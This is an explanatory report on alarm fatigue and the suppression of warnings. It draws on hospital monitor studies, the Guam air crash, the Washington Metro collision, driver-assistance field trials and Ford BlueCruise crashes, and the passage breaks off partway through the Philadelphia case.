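*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known direct test of alarm fatigue on the job. It used video of nurses at work and found that the more non-actionable alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to a new one. This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but busy periods could also produce more alarms and leave nurses less time to answer them. An observational study can't fully separate those explanations.

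*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) describes the link between the number of alarms and fatigue as generally accepted, but notes that evidence on its exact strength is lacking and that researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

Nurses leave many alarms without a proper response. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before an intervention to improve alarm handling, and to 46.9% after it. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm, ignoring it or deactivating it without looking for the cause. More than half of the responses were still ineffective after the intervention, which suggests that training alone does not solve the problem.

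### Waiting a few seconds at the bedside

A hospital monitor can use a delay like Uber's one-second delay, sounding an alarm only if the abnormal reading persists. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) estimated the benefit in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, using alarms they observed at a hospital in Utah. Each patient's room had about six alarms an hour, and staff acted on 23% of them within five minutes. According to Pierson, in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the other alarms.

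This result came from a calculation rather than a trial. If the wait removed none of the alarms that staff acted on, the room would have had about three alarms an hour, and staff would have acted on nearly half of them. That assumption is optimistic, because some useful alarms may also last less than 19 seconds. The method also counts an alarm as dispensable if staff ignored it, even if they should have responded, which can inflate the number of alarms that seem safe to suppress.

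Records of how long alarms last give similar results for longer waits:

| Alarms | Wait | Share that would not have sounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms that led to no action, Utah | 19 seconds | 67% |
| Possible poor blood supply to the heart, San Francisco | 30 seconds | 80% |
| The same alarms, San Francisco | 60 seconds | 91% |
| Oxygen and pulse alarms, newborn unit in Kenya | Just over 30 seconds | 87% |

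The Kenyan figure comes from *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), which analysed 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen sensors. Many lasted only two seconds. A brief alarm may be accurate, because a baby's oxygen level can drop and recover by itself, but there is usually little for a nurse to do once it has recovered.

The case for delaying alarms is clearest for the San Francisco alarms in the second and third rows. They go off when part of the ECG shifts in a way that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood. A one-minute delay would remove 91% of these alarms without losing any episode that met the diagnostic criterion, which requires the shift to last at least a minute. Drew and colleagues recommend letting hospitals set such delays.

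Waiting doesn't help when the cause of a false alarm is permanent. The patient with the weak ECG signal would still have had a weak signal 19 seconds later. Some monitors already wait until they have detected no beat for about five or six seconds before sounding the alarm for no heartbeat, and two-thirds of those alarms were still false.

### Why the same wait costs more in a car

Nineteen seconds is about 6% of the five minutes that Görges and colleagues allowed for an effective response, but a car at 45 mph travels more than 380 metres in that time. In Tempe, Uber's one-second wait used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained after the software recognised the emergency.

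How much of the available time a delay uses therefore matters more than how many seconds it lasts. It also matters how much more effort the response then takes. A nurse who reaches a patient 19 seconds later can usually give the same treatment, but a driver who starts braking a second later has to brake harder, and with a little more delay braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Waiting before sounding an alarm is also more informative at the bedside than on the road. Excluding the patient with the implanted device, most of the true tachycardia episodes in San Francisco ended before they had lasted long enough to need treatment, so waiting would have shown that they didn't need it. A pedestrian may also step out of danger, but the car keeps getting closer during the wait.

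A 19-second wait that is harmless for a low oxygen reading might be harmful when a patient's heart has stopped, because the delay before resuscitation matters a great deal. A sensible design sets a different wait for each alarm. It should also tell staff when protection is missing. If electrical noise on the ECG continues, the San Francisco monitors stop detecting dangerous rhythms, but they sound a continuous foghorn tone to alert the nurse. Uber's car gave its operator no such signal when the one-second wait began.

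### Have quieter wards saved lives?

The studies of delays estimate how many alarms a hospital could remove, but they do not establish that patients do better afterwards. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) reviews how frequent alarms affect nurses. Sparing nurses needless noise is a good reason to reduce alarms, though it isn't evidence of fewer deaths.

Even a real effect on deaths would be hard to detect. In one month, six patients in five San Francisco units had a tachycardia that needed treatment, or about 72 a year at that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of them died because of a missed alarm and that a new alarm policy halved those deaths. The units would go from about four such deaths a year to two, a drop that could easily happen by chance. A convincing study would need many hospitals or many years.

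It would also have to look for harm, because a stricter alarm could miss patients whom the old one caught. Those cases would be rare as well, so a hospital could record far fewer alarms and no change in deaths, and still not know whether the new settings were safer.

### Guam: the warning that could not sound

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill on Guam on the night of 6 August 1997, about three nautical miles short of the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The part of the landing system that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to follow a series of minimum altitudes on the way down, and they descended too early.

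Air traffic controllers had a system meant to catch this mistake, the minimum safe altitude warning. It alerts a controller when an aircraft is below the lowest safe altitude for the ground beneath it, and the controller can then warn the crew by radio.

On Guam, the warning had produced so many false alarms that people complained, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, changed the software. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a private record of air crashes, describes the change as a patch that made the program useless. The patch blocked alerts for aircraft within 54 nautical miles of the radar. Because the system covered a radius of only 55 miles, alerts still worked only in a ring one mile wide, out at sea.

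The complaints were probably reasonable. Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in their study of US air traffic control were nuisances. Aircraft have to fly low to land, so a system that detects low aircraft near an airport will often flag safe ones. But aircraft are also most likely to hit a hill there. To remove the false alerts, the FAA's change removed the alerts from the area where controllers most needed them.

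The Guam patch removed every alert in the blocked area, however low the aircraft flew and however long it stayed there. A higher threshold or a short wait still allows an alert when the evidence of danger is strong enough or lasts long enough.

The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to adequately brief and carry out the approach, and the other two crew members' failure to adequately monitor him. It lists the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors. It also lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and its failure to manage the system adequately.

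Two FAA publications describe this differently. FAA (2022) repeats the NTSB's finding that the FAA's quality assurance for the warning was inadequate and that intentionally inhibiting the warning contributed to the crash. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, also lists the inhibition as a contributing factor and says it was "due to reliability concerns", but omits the NTSB's criticism of how the agency managed the system afterwards.

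The NTSB thought a working alert would have given the crew time to avoid the hill. The radar controller would have received the alert and told the tower controller, who would have told the crew. Each of them would have had to respond quickly, including controllers who were used to false alarms from the same system. The aircraft's own equipment called out its height from 100 feet down to 20 just before the impact, but by then it was too late, and crews hear the same callouts on a normal landing. An alert from the ground would have come earlier and could not have been mistaken for a routine callout.

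### Washington: 8,000 alarms a week

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train going at least 44 mph ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a section of track that could not detect trains.

Metro divided its track into about 3,000 sections and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a missing signal means the section is occupied. Five days before the crash, a crew replaced a component in one section and increased the power of its transmitter. A stray signal from the electronics then imitated the normal one, so the system treated the section as empty when a train was on it.

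For five days, the system lost track of nearly every train that crossed that section. Undetected trains received no speed commands and began to stop, but most had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system could detect them again. The struck train entered at about 25 mph and stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system then authorized the next train to travel at 55 mph.

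The control centre did have alarms for faulty track sections:

- About 5,000 times a week, an alarm went off because a section was reporting a train that the software judged not to be there.
- About 3,000 times a week, an alarm went off because a section was reporting itself empty when the software judged that it should be occupied, the kind of fault behind the crash.

Together, the two kinds of alarm averaged one every 76 seconds across the network, and around 100 sections produced most of them. Because there were so many, Metro had classed both kinds as minor. If a controller did not acknowledge a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, and the symbol on the controller's screen went back to normal.

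IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure* describes these as false reports of occupied and vacant track. The track reports were often false, but many alarms about them were correct, since the equipment was malfunctioning. For a controller trying to keep trains apart, these alarms were closer to nuisance alerts, because they were true and frequent but called for no obvious action. This makes them riskier to dismiss as a group, because a harmless fault and a lethal one could produce the same alarm.

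The Metro software also suppressed some events entirely. Faulty sections could create "ghost" trains on the controllers' screens. If every sign of a train disappeared and did not return within 30 seconds, the software deleted the train without an alarm. It removed more than 1,000 ghosts a week this way. The same rule could also delete a real train that had stopped in a section unable to detect it, hiding the most dangerous kind of failure from controllers.

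The NTSB concluded that the number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that no one could have expected them to foresee the collision or warn either operator. In a news report by Tyson (2010), NTSB investigator Ruben Payan said the alarms "were being ignored" because there were so many. The agency did not treat this as carelessness. It was unclear what Metro required controllers to do about such an alarm, and their screens were not designed to warn of a collision.

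The operator of the moving train had no better chance. A curve and a fence at first hid the stopped train from her. When her own train paused, she told passengers that another train was ahead, probably because the automatic system normally stopped her for that reason. When the system started her train again, she had good reason to think the way was clear. She applied the emergency brake, but too late. Her trust resembles the automation complacency that psychologists have produced in the laboratory, though closer monitoring could not have let her see around the curve.

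### Was the flood of alarms to blame?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which does not mention alarms, attributes the crash to the faulty track equipment and Metro's failure to use a better test that its engineers had devised after two near-collisions in 2005. The test used a metal connection across the middle of a track section to imitate a train. It would have exposed the fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew it was required. Metro's lack of a safety culture and its poor maintenance and monitoring of the train control system were among the contributing factors.

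There is another reason not to attribute everything to alarm fatigue. The leader of the crew that installed the component noticed that the section's signal kept switching between occupied and vacant, and she reported it. The maintenance centre opened a work order but took no other immediate action. The line had ten outstanding work orders, including this one, which is not an overwhelming number. The system stayed in service even though her report had identified the right section out of 3,000.

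The NTSB found that managers gave such malfunctions low priority and that this probably influenced how controllers, technicians and train operators responded. On this account, alarms were frequent partly because Metro tolerated the faults, and staff came to believe the faults did not matter, both because the alarms were so frequent and because managers gave them low priority. Fewer alarms would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on the rest.

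Metro could have built a better alarm with the data it already had. The software that set train speeds did not use trains' positions from a moment earlier, so it did not treat a train's sudden disappearance as impossible. Uber's software had a similar weakness, since it discarded an object's history when the object's label changed. Metro already had a tool that searched past records for track sections that had lost trains. After the crash, Metro began using the tool twice a day and started work on a version that would also account for each train's length and how fast it could speed up or slow down.

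### Two faults found by one agency

The NTSB criticised the FAA for silencing a warning and Metro for a system that gave too many. These criticisms are compatible because both organisations had a detector that produced too many useless alerts, and neither repaired it before people died. The FAA stopped the alerts from reaching controllers, while Metro let them appear but downgraded and deleted them, which had much the same effect once controllers had stopped paying attention.

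The agency judged the deliberate inhibition of the Guam alert more harshly, naming it as a contributing cause. It discussed the Metro alarms mainly to explain why the controllers could not have prevented the crash. One likely reason is that a working Guam alert would have identified the aircraft in danger while there was still time to help, whereas a Metro alarm identified a faulty piece of track, and a controller would have needed more information to know that a train was about to hit another.

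Accident reports are a poor guide to how often suppression works. The NTSB investigates crashes, so it has no reason to write about a noisy warning that someone switched off without consequences. The two reports also give no threshold for how many false alarms would justify suppressing a warning.

After the Washington crash, the NTSB urged Metro to detect lost trains in real time and generate automatic alerts that would prompt immediate action, such as stopping trains or restricting their speed. It also supported work to reduce false alarms. Metro was considering a design in which the new alarm would automatically cut off speed commands to the affected track, so that the train behind a lost one could be stopped without waiting for a controller to notice the alarm.

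## Collision and lane warnings in ordinary cars

Most car owners can switch a warning off, which nurses and air traffic controllers usually cannot do with their alarms. In US field trials and surveys, drivers have mostly kept forward collision warning on. They have been much more likely to turn off lane departure warning, which alerts them when the car crosses a lane marking without a turn signal. Forward collision warning reduces crashes, even though most of its alerts come when the driver has little or no need to brake.

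### Warnings in borrowed cars

In 2003, researchers at the University of Michigan began lending members of the public Buick LeSabres fitted with a radar-based collision warning. Ninety-six people drove the cars for three or four weeks each and covered a total of 137,000 miles. The warnings stayed off for the first week so that the researchers could record how each person normally drove. General Motors (GM) led the project, known as ACAS, and NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005) gives the results.

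People in shorter pilot tests had liked the system, but the first drivers to use it for weeks were much less happy, mainly because of needless alerts. Stationary objects beside the road caused about half of the alerts. The engineers then wrote new software that suppressed every alert about a stationary object unless the radar had earlier detected it moving. This version could still warn drivers about a car that braked to a halt ahead, but not about one that had stopped in the lane before the radar detected it. Fifteen people drove with the original software, 15 with the suppression, and the remaining 66 with a final version that restored the suppressed alerts and filtered out needless ones in other ways.

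With the final version, drivers got 1.1 imminent alerts per 100 miles, though the rate for individuals ranged from 0.08 to 4.34. When they were controlling the speed themselves, the alerts had these causes:

| Cause of the alert | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Stationary object that was never in the car's path | 36% |
| Moving vehicle in the car's lane for only part of the approach, such as one turning off | 32% |
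| Moving vehicle in the car's lane throughout | 27% |
| Moving vehicle that was never in the car's path | 3% |
| Vehicle crossing the car's path | 2% |
| Anything else, including a vehicle stopped in the lane | Under 1% |

(The 27% of true alerts that Campbell and colleagues report, and the data from 66 drivers that Lees and Lee cite, match this trial, so they are probably not separate evidence.)

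Drivers braked after 88% of the alerts about a vehicle that stayed in their lane, but after only 30% of alerts where a turn or lane change usually resolved the conflict. They evidently looked at the road before deciding what to do. The researchers also searched for alerts that had helped, such as those where the driver was looking away or then braked hard. They found 13, or roughly one in 60 at the reported alert rate.

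Only one of 240 alerts about stationary objects concerned a vehicle that was really in the way, and that driver did not seem to need the warning. The project's final report therefore recommended dropping such alerts while keeping those about vehicles that had stopped after the radar detected them moving. (Ford's BlueCruise later raised the same problem.)

Under the rule for single alerts, an alert with a one in 240 chance of being right is worth giving if a miss is more than 239 times as bad as a false alarm. Hitting a stopped car at speed could easily be that much worse than hearing a needless beep. But 239 needless beeps may make a driver slower to respond to other alerts. The estimate of one in 240 is also very rough because it rests on a single true case, and the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 40 to one in 10,000.

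Alerts about a stationary vehicle in the car's path were more common when adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, was controlling the car's speed. They made up 6% of alerts in that mode. By the trial's rates, that is six or seven alerts in about 29,000 miles, compared with one in 49,000 miles of manual driving. Some of those vehicles may have been moving when the radar first detected them. Still, the cruise control did not brake for stationary objects, so alerts about them, which seemed the most dispensable in manual driving, were more useful when it was on.

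Drivers had mixed opinions of the warning. Without a stated price, 45% said they would probably or definitely buy it, but at $1,000 no more than 35% were interested. Many thought it would be good for other people, and older and young drivers each recommended it for the other group. In the trial, drivers showed no change in how often they got into conflicts with the vehicle ahead or how quickly they braked. They followed a little less closely, spending 26% of their following time less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, down from 30%.

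### A second trial, with cars and trucks

A later Michigan trial, known as IVBSS, combined several warnings in one system. In the trial, 108 people drove Honda Accords for 213,309 miles over about six weeks each, and 18 professional drivers drove trucks for 601,844 miles over ten months (Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2011, *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report*). The researchers counted a warning as invalid if the system had misjudged the situation, so a correct but useless warning still counted as valid.

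| Warning | Cars, per 100 miles | Share invalid | Trucks, per 100 miles | Share invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward collision | 0.4 | 55% | 3.3 | 55% |
| Drifting out of lane | 7.0 | 6% | 13.0 | 2% |
| Unsafe lane change | 0.63 | 3% | 2.0 | 80% |
| Too fast for a curve | 0.42 | 40% | – | – |

The 80% figure is based on 1.6 invalid lane-change warnings per 100 miles. The same report gives 3.0 elsewhere, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total of 2.0.

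Car and truck drivers had the same share of invalid collision warnings, but truck drivers heard far more of them. If people drove evenly throughout the trial, the average car driver got about three invalid warnings in the four weeks when the system was on, while the average truck driver got nearly 500 in eight months. Some truck drivers who received a high share of invalid warnings said they had begun to ignore the system. Yet truck drivers as a group responded faster when closing on a vehicle ahead than they had before the system was turned on, and 15 of the 18 preferred a truck with the system to one without. This is some of the best evidence that people can hear hundreds of false warnings and still benefit from the true ones, though it comes from only 18 professional drivers, all of them volunteers.

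The clearest benefit for car drivers was better lane keeping. Their lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles, and they signalled more often when changing lanes, apparently because the car alerted them when they did not. Of these drivers, 72% said they would like to have the system, though most would pay no more than $750. They rated the lane warnings above the collision warning, and their least favourite feature was the brief brake pulse that came with the collision warning.

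Sayer and colleagues suggest a way to remove some invalid warnings without raising the threshold. Many of these warnings came from the same signs, guardrails and bridges each time a vehicle passed them. A car could record where the driver repeatedly ignored a warning and discount the object there on later trips. This would most help drivers who pass the same bridge every day, but the car might then fail to warn them about a vehicle broken down under the bridge.

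### A year in the owner's own car

People who borrow a car for a few weeks know that researchers are studying them, and they may put up with a warning they would turn off in their own car. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) avoided much of this problem by collecting data remotely, with the owners' consent, from 1,958 GM cars for about a year. The cars had camera-based warnings and came from 48 states.

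Owners had collision warning on for about 91% of their driving time and lane departure warning for about 50%. One likely reason is that lane alerts were much more frequent. The median rate was 37.4 per 100 miles for lane alerts and 1.1 for imminent collision alerts at the most popular setting. At those rates, somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 12 lane alerts a day and one imminent collision alert every three days.

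How often drivers kept warnings off also varied with the type of alert. Chevrolet owners had only beeps, while Cadillac owners could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and used the seat about 90% of the time. Lane warning was off about 70% of the time for drivers who got beeps and less than 40% for those who used the seat. Collision warning was off about 16% of the time with beeps and 6% or less with the seat. Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vibration. But a seat vibration is also more private than a beep, which passengers can hear and take as criticism of the driving.

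Drivers came to dislike the lane warning more with experience. In the Chevrolets, the share of trips with lane warning mostly off rose from 38% to 78% over roughly the first 11,000 miles, then levelled off. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of that change. Lane alerts also became more frequent as mileage increased, whether or not the driver had the warning on. This casts some doubt on whether the improved lane keeping in the IVBSS trial would have lasted, although the systems were different.

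Drivers responded selectively to collision warnings. They braked within three seconds after 81% of the alerts about a vehicle that was slowing ahead and 76% of those about a stopped one, but after 19% of those where the vehicle was no longer in front of them four seconds later. The alerts about slowing and stopped vehicles mattered most, though they made up less than a fifth of the total. Bliss's probability matchers would have braked far less often after these alerts, but these drivers could see the vehicle ahead, and many would have braked without a warning.

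The cars allowed a partial check on this because, even with the warning switched off, they kept recording when an alert would have come. When a vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers without the alert braked only 0.07 seconds later on average than drivers with it, which is about two metres of travel at 60 mph. The alert made little difference to the average driver, who was probably already watching the road, but the average is weak evidence about the rare driver who was not.

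### Why drivers keep one warning and reject the other

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealers for service:

| Survey | Lane systems on | Collision systems on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hondas, 2015 | About 33% | All but one of 184 cars |
| Nine manufacturers, 2016 | 51% | 93% |
| Six manufacturers, published in 2025 | 87% | 94% |

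ITS International reported the Honda results. The 2016 lane figure comes from *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018), which is based on observations of 983 vehicles. The figure agrees closely with the GM data, although the IIHS recorded each vehicle's setting once, at a dealer, while GM's cars recorded theirs throughout the year.

False alerts explain only part of drivers' dislike of lane warnings. Some drivers complained of false lane alerts from causes such as unclear lane markings, according to WTOP's *Study* (2017). But only 6% of lane warnings in the IVBSS cars were invalid, compared with 55% of collision warnings. Most lane alerts are technically correct, but the system relies on the turn signal to tell a deliberate lane change from a drift. Many people do not signal consistently, so they get alerts about lane changes they meant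 to make. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* gives annoyance as the reason many people switch the systems off.

This qualifies Lees and Lee's finding that drivers trusted unnecessary alarms they could explain. A driver can understand why the car beeps at every unsignalled lane change and still not want to hear the warning 12 times a day.

Drivers may leave a warning on even if they don't like it. IVBSS drivers rated collision warning lower than lane warning, yet most owners in the other studies left collision warning on. Drivers who rarely hear a warning have little reason to turn it off. The lane warning in the IVBSS cars was also easier to tolerate than many on the market, because it vibrated the seat and came about seven times per 100 miles, a fifth of the median rate in the GM study.

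In the newest survey, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) observed more than 2,000 cars from model years 2017 to 2023 around Washington, DC. Their figure for lane-system use was 87%, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*. In F&I and Showroom, Cox attributed the rise in use partly to growing acceptance and partly to designs that are less annoying and a little harder to turn off. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* reports that drivers were more likely to leave a system on if they had to disable it through a menu rather than with a button, so some of the increase may reflect the inconvenience of turning systems off. Use was also higher with vibrating alerts, which fits the GM data.

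### Fewer crashes despite needless alerts

Researchers usually estimate a feature's effect on crashes by comparing crashes it could prevent with crashes it could not. The latter serve as a control for how much and where people drive. If cars without collision warning hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 200 control crashes, and cars with it do so 80 times for every 200, the estimated reduction is 20%.

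*Field effectiveness of General Motors advanced driver assistance and headlighting systems* applies this method to GM cars, with adjustments for ten other factors:

| Feature | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with an injury in the striking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision warning | 20% | 31% |
| Automatic emergency braking, camera only | 38% | 54% |
| Automatic emergency braking with radar | 45% | 59% |

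Collision warning thus prevented about one in five of these crashes, although most of its alerts were needless. This is consistent with the ACAS trial, which found no change in braking or conflicts. Its drivers covered too few miles to measure an effect on crashes, and a warning can prevent a crash when the driver happens to be looking away, even if it does not change how that person normally drives.

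The estimates for emergency braking are roughly twice as high, probably because the car can brake even if the driver misses or ignores the alert. IIHS similarly estimates that collision warning combined with emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% (*Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers*).

Lane departure warning appears to prevent a smaller share of relevant crashes than collision warning does. It reduced lane departure crashes by an estimated 10% in the GM analysis, and single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by an estimated 11% in the IIHS analysis. Both estimates include cars whose drivers had turned the warning off. If the warning was on only half the time, as in the GM telematics study, and had no effect while off, a 10% reduction overall would mean about 20% while it was on. The same adjustment raises the figure for collision warning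 only from 20% to 22%. Much of the gap between the two warnings could therefore exist because drivers turn lane departure warning off more often. This calculation assumes that drivers who keep the warning on are otherwise like those who turn it off, which may be wrong.

### When the car brakes for nothing

A driver who hears a false alert can look up, see an empty road and carry on. When automatic braking is triggered falsely, the car slows before the driver can make that check, and a driver behind who isn't paying attention may hit it.

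Designers therefore make cars brake automatically much less often than they make them warn the driver. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, followed 1,021 Cadillacs for nearly 12 million miles. The cars' emergency braking systems, which could brake alone or strengthen the driver's braking, activated about once every 10,000 miles. Imminent collision alerts were about 100 times as frequent in the earlier GM study, but the cars and sensors differed, so the ratio is approximate. More than half of the activations lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds and came at 10 mph or less, so drivers may not have felt them. In 44% of the cars, the systems never activated. Owners left them fully on for 96% of their driving time.

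To look for false braking, the researchers checked whether cars had braked repeatedly in the same place, as they might under a sign that the radar misidentified as an obstacle. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks where the cars were moving slowly. None involved more than one car. This suggests that fixed objects are not a common cause of false braking, but the method cannot detect braking for a one-off shadow or stray reflection.

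Whether false braking causes a crash depends largely on the driver behind. If that driver starts at the same speed and brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. They collide if:

speed lost × reaction time > original speed × following time

Here, following time is the gap in seconds between the two cars. At 65 mph, the braking car can lose this much speed before the car behind hits it:

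| Following time | Driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds | Driver behind reacts in 2.5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 22 mph | 13 mph |
| 1 second | 43 mph | 26 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | No collision, even if it stops | 39 mph |

Brief false braking is therefore survivable at most following distances, but a false emergency stop is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. Close following is common. Before they had any warnings, the ACAS drivers spent 30% of their following time less than a second behind the vehicle ahead. The formula also underestimates the risk to a car with a heavy truck behind it, because the truck may not be able to brake as hard as the car.

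Field evidence on such collisions is limited but fairly encouraging. In an NHTSA study of 150 tractor-trailers, researchers sampled 6,000 activations of collision avoidance systems from more than three million miles of driving. FleetOwner's *NHTSA study collision avoidance systems can reduce crashes* reports that none was associated with a collision, including one from behind. The true rate is therefore probably below one collision in 2,000 activations. But the sample included alerts as well as braking, so the limit for braking alone is weaker.

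NHTSA began investigating phantom braking in Teslas in 2022 and has also investigated it in Hondas. Even a very low rate of phantom braking can matter across a large fleet. Suppose a car model brakes hard for no reason once every five million miles. A study as large as the Cadillac one would probably record two or three cases, too few to stand out. A million such cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, would produce about 2,400 cases a year. Owners' complaints can reveal the problem, but they don't show how often it happens, because many owners never complain and some may mistake correct braking for a fault.

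A designer can reduce the danger by limiting how much speed the car may lose before its sensors confirm the hazard. According to the formula, a limit of 10 mph would prevent a collision in every case in the table. However, the limit would also weaken braking at the start of a real emergency, when stopping distance matters most.

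## Ford BlueCruise: ignoring stopped vehicles at highway speed

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while it steers and controls the speed, but they must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Ford had designed the cars' cruise control not to respond to stopped vehicles at that speed because it was worried about false detections, which was also the reason for Uber's one-second wait.

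NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the second stage of a defect investigation, gives the cut-off as 62 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives it as 65 mph. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so they were above the cut-off by either figure.

### Why the cruise control ignores stopped vehicles

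BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. Above a cut-off speed, the cruise control does not slow for an object that its sensors have never detected moving, such as a car that broke down before the Mach-E came within range. Engineers in the ACAS trial had used the same rule to suppress collision alerts about two decades earlier.

Ford told the NTSB that the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden, needless slowing could affect the traffic around the car.

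Radar measures an object's speed well, so a moving vehicle stands out from the background. A stopped car approaches at the Mach-E's own speed, but so does every sign, guardrail and bridge. To tell the stopped car from the rest, the software needs to know exactly where each object is. An error of one degree in direction is 2.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres, which could make a vehicle on the shoulder appear to be in the traffic lane. Curves make this harder. The curve at the Philadelphia crash site originally had a radius of 5,729 feet. On a curve like that, an object 150 metres straight ahead of the Mach-E is more than 6 metres, or nearly two lanes, to the side of the Mach-E's lane.

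A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge by its shape. But at 150 metres a car looks about a third wider than the full moon, and at night the camera may pick up little more than the car's lights. In Philadelphia, investigators could not tell from the Ford's saved pictures whether the stopped car's tail lights were on or just reflecting the headlights, though the pictures had very low resolution.

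Speed matters because cruise control normally brakes gently and therefore has to start early. The table compares an assumed comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s² with emergency braking at 1 g:

| Speed | Distance to stop at 3 m/s² | Distance to stop at 1 g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 mph | 67 m | 21 m |
| 62 mph | 128 m | 39 m |
| 75 mph | 187 m | 57 m |

At 75 mph, the cruise control would have to start braking for a stopped vehicle while the evidence was still poor. Emergency braking can wait until the object is about 60 metres away, when the sensor data should be much clearer. This is a reasonable argument for Ford's rule, provided the car's other functions can handle the stopped vehicles that the cruise control ignores.

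But Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of emergency braking to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to react in conditions like those of the two crashes, at high speed and at night. The backup was therefore weak in the same conditions where Ford had ruled out a cruise control response, so avoiding a crash depended mainly on the driver.

### What the driver loses

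In the 75 mph example, gentle braking would begin about 5.6 seconds before the car reached the obstacle. A driver looking at a screen might feel the car slow and look up, even without an audible alert. If the system suppresses this braking, the car keeps its speed, and the driver gets no cue unless the collision warning or emergency braking activates.

Everyday experience can also mislead the driver. The car slows to a halt when the traffic it is following does, and at lower speeds it may slow for a vehicle that was already stopped. A driver who has seen it do both could expect the same at 70 mph. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it does not mention the speed cut-off for stopped vehicles. Many of the complaints NHTSA reviewed described the lack of slowing as unexpected. Owners said they had to brake hard or that emergency braking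 had to activate.

The cut-off is also well within BlueCruise's normal speed range. The hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways, at up to 80 mph. A second mode, which requires the driver to hold the wheel, works at up to 113 mph.

### San Antonio: two reminders in 30 seconds

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E struck a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The crash killed the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. Investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

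The road was dry, straight and lit. An attentive driver would have seen the Honda clearly from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. Another driver, who by her own estimate came upon the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, changed lanes and avoided it.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column monitored where he was looking, and the car gave him an attention reminder if he looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. He got two reminders, each with a message and a chime, at 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact.

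In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the five-second timer, so he got no further reminder, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

He later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts. But the car's data show that it gave him two reminders, so his memory is weak evidence that no collision warning sounded.

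### Philadelphia: eyes on the road, phone on the wheel

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. The crash killed both drivers, one of whom was standing beside the Elantra while the other was getting out of it.

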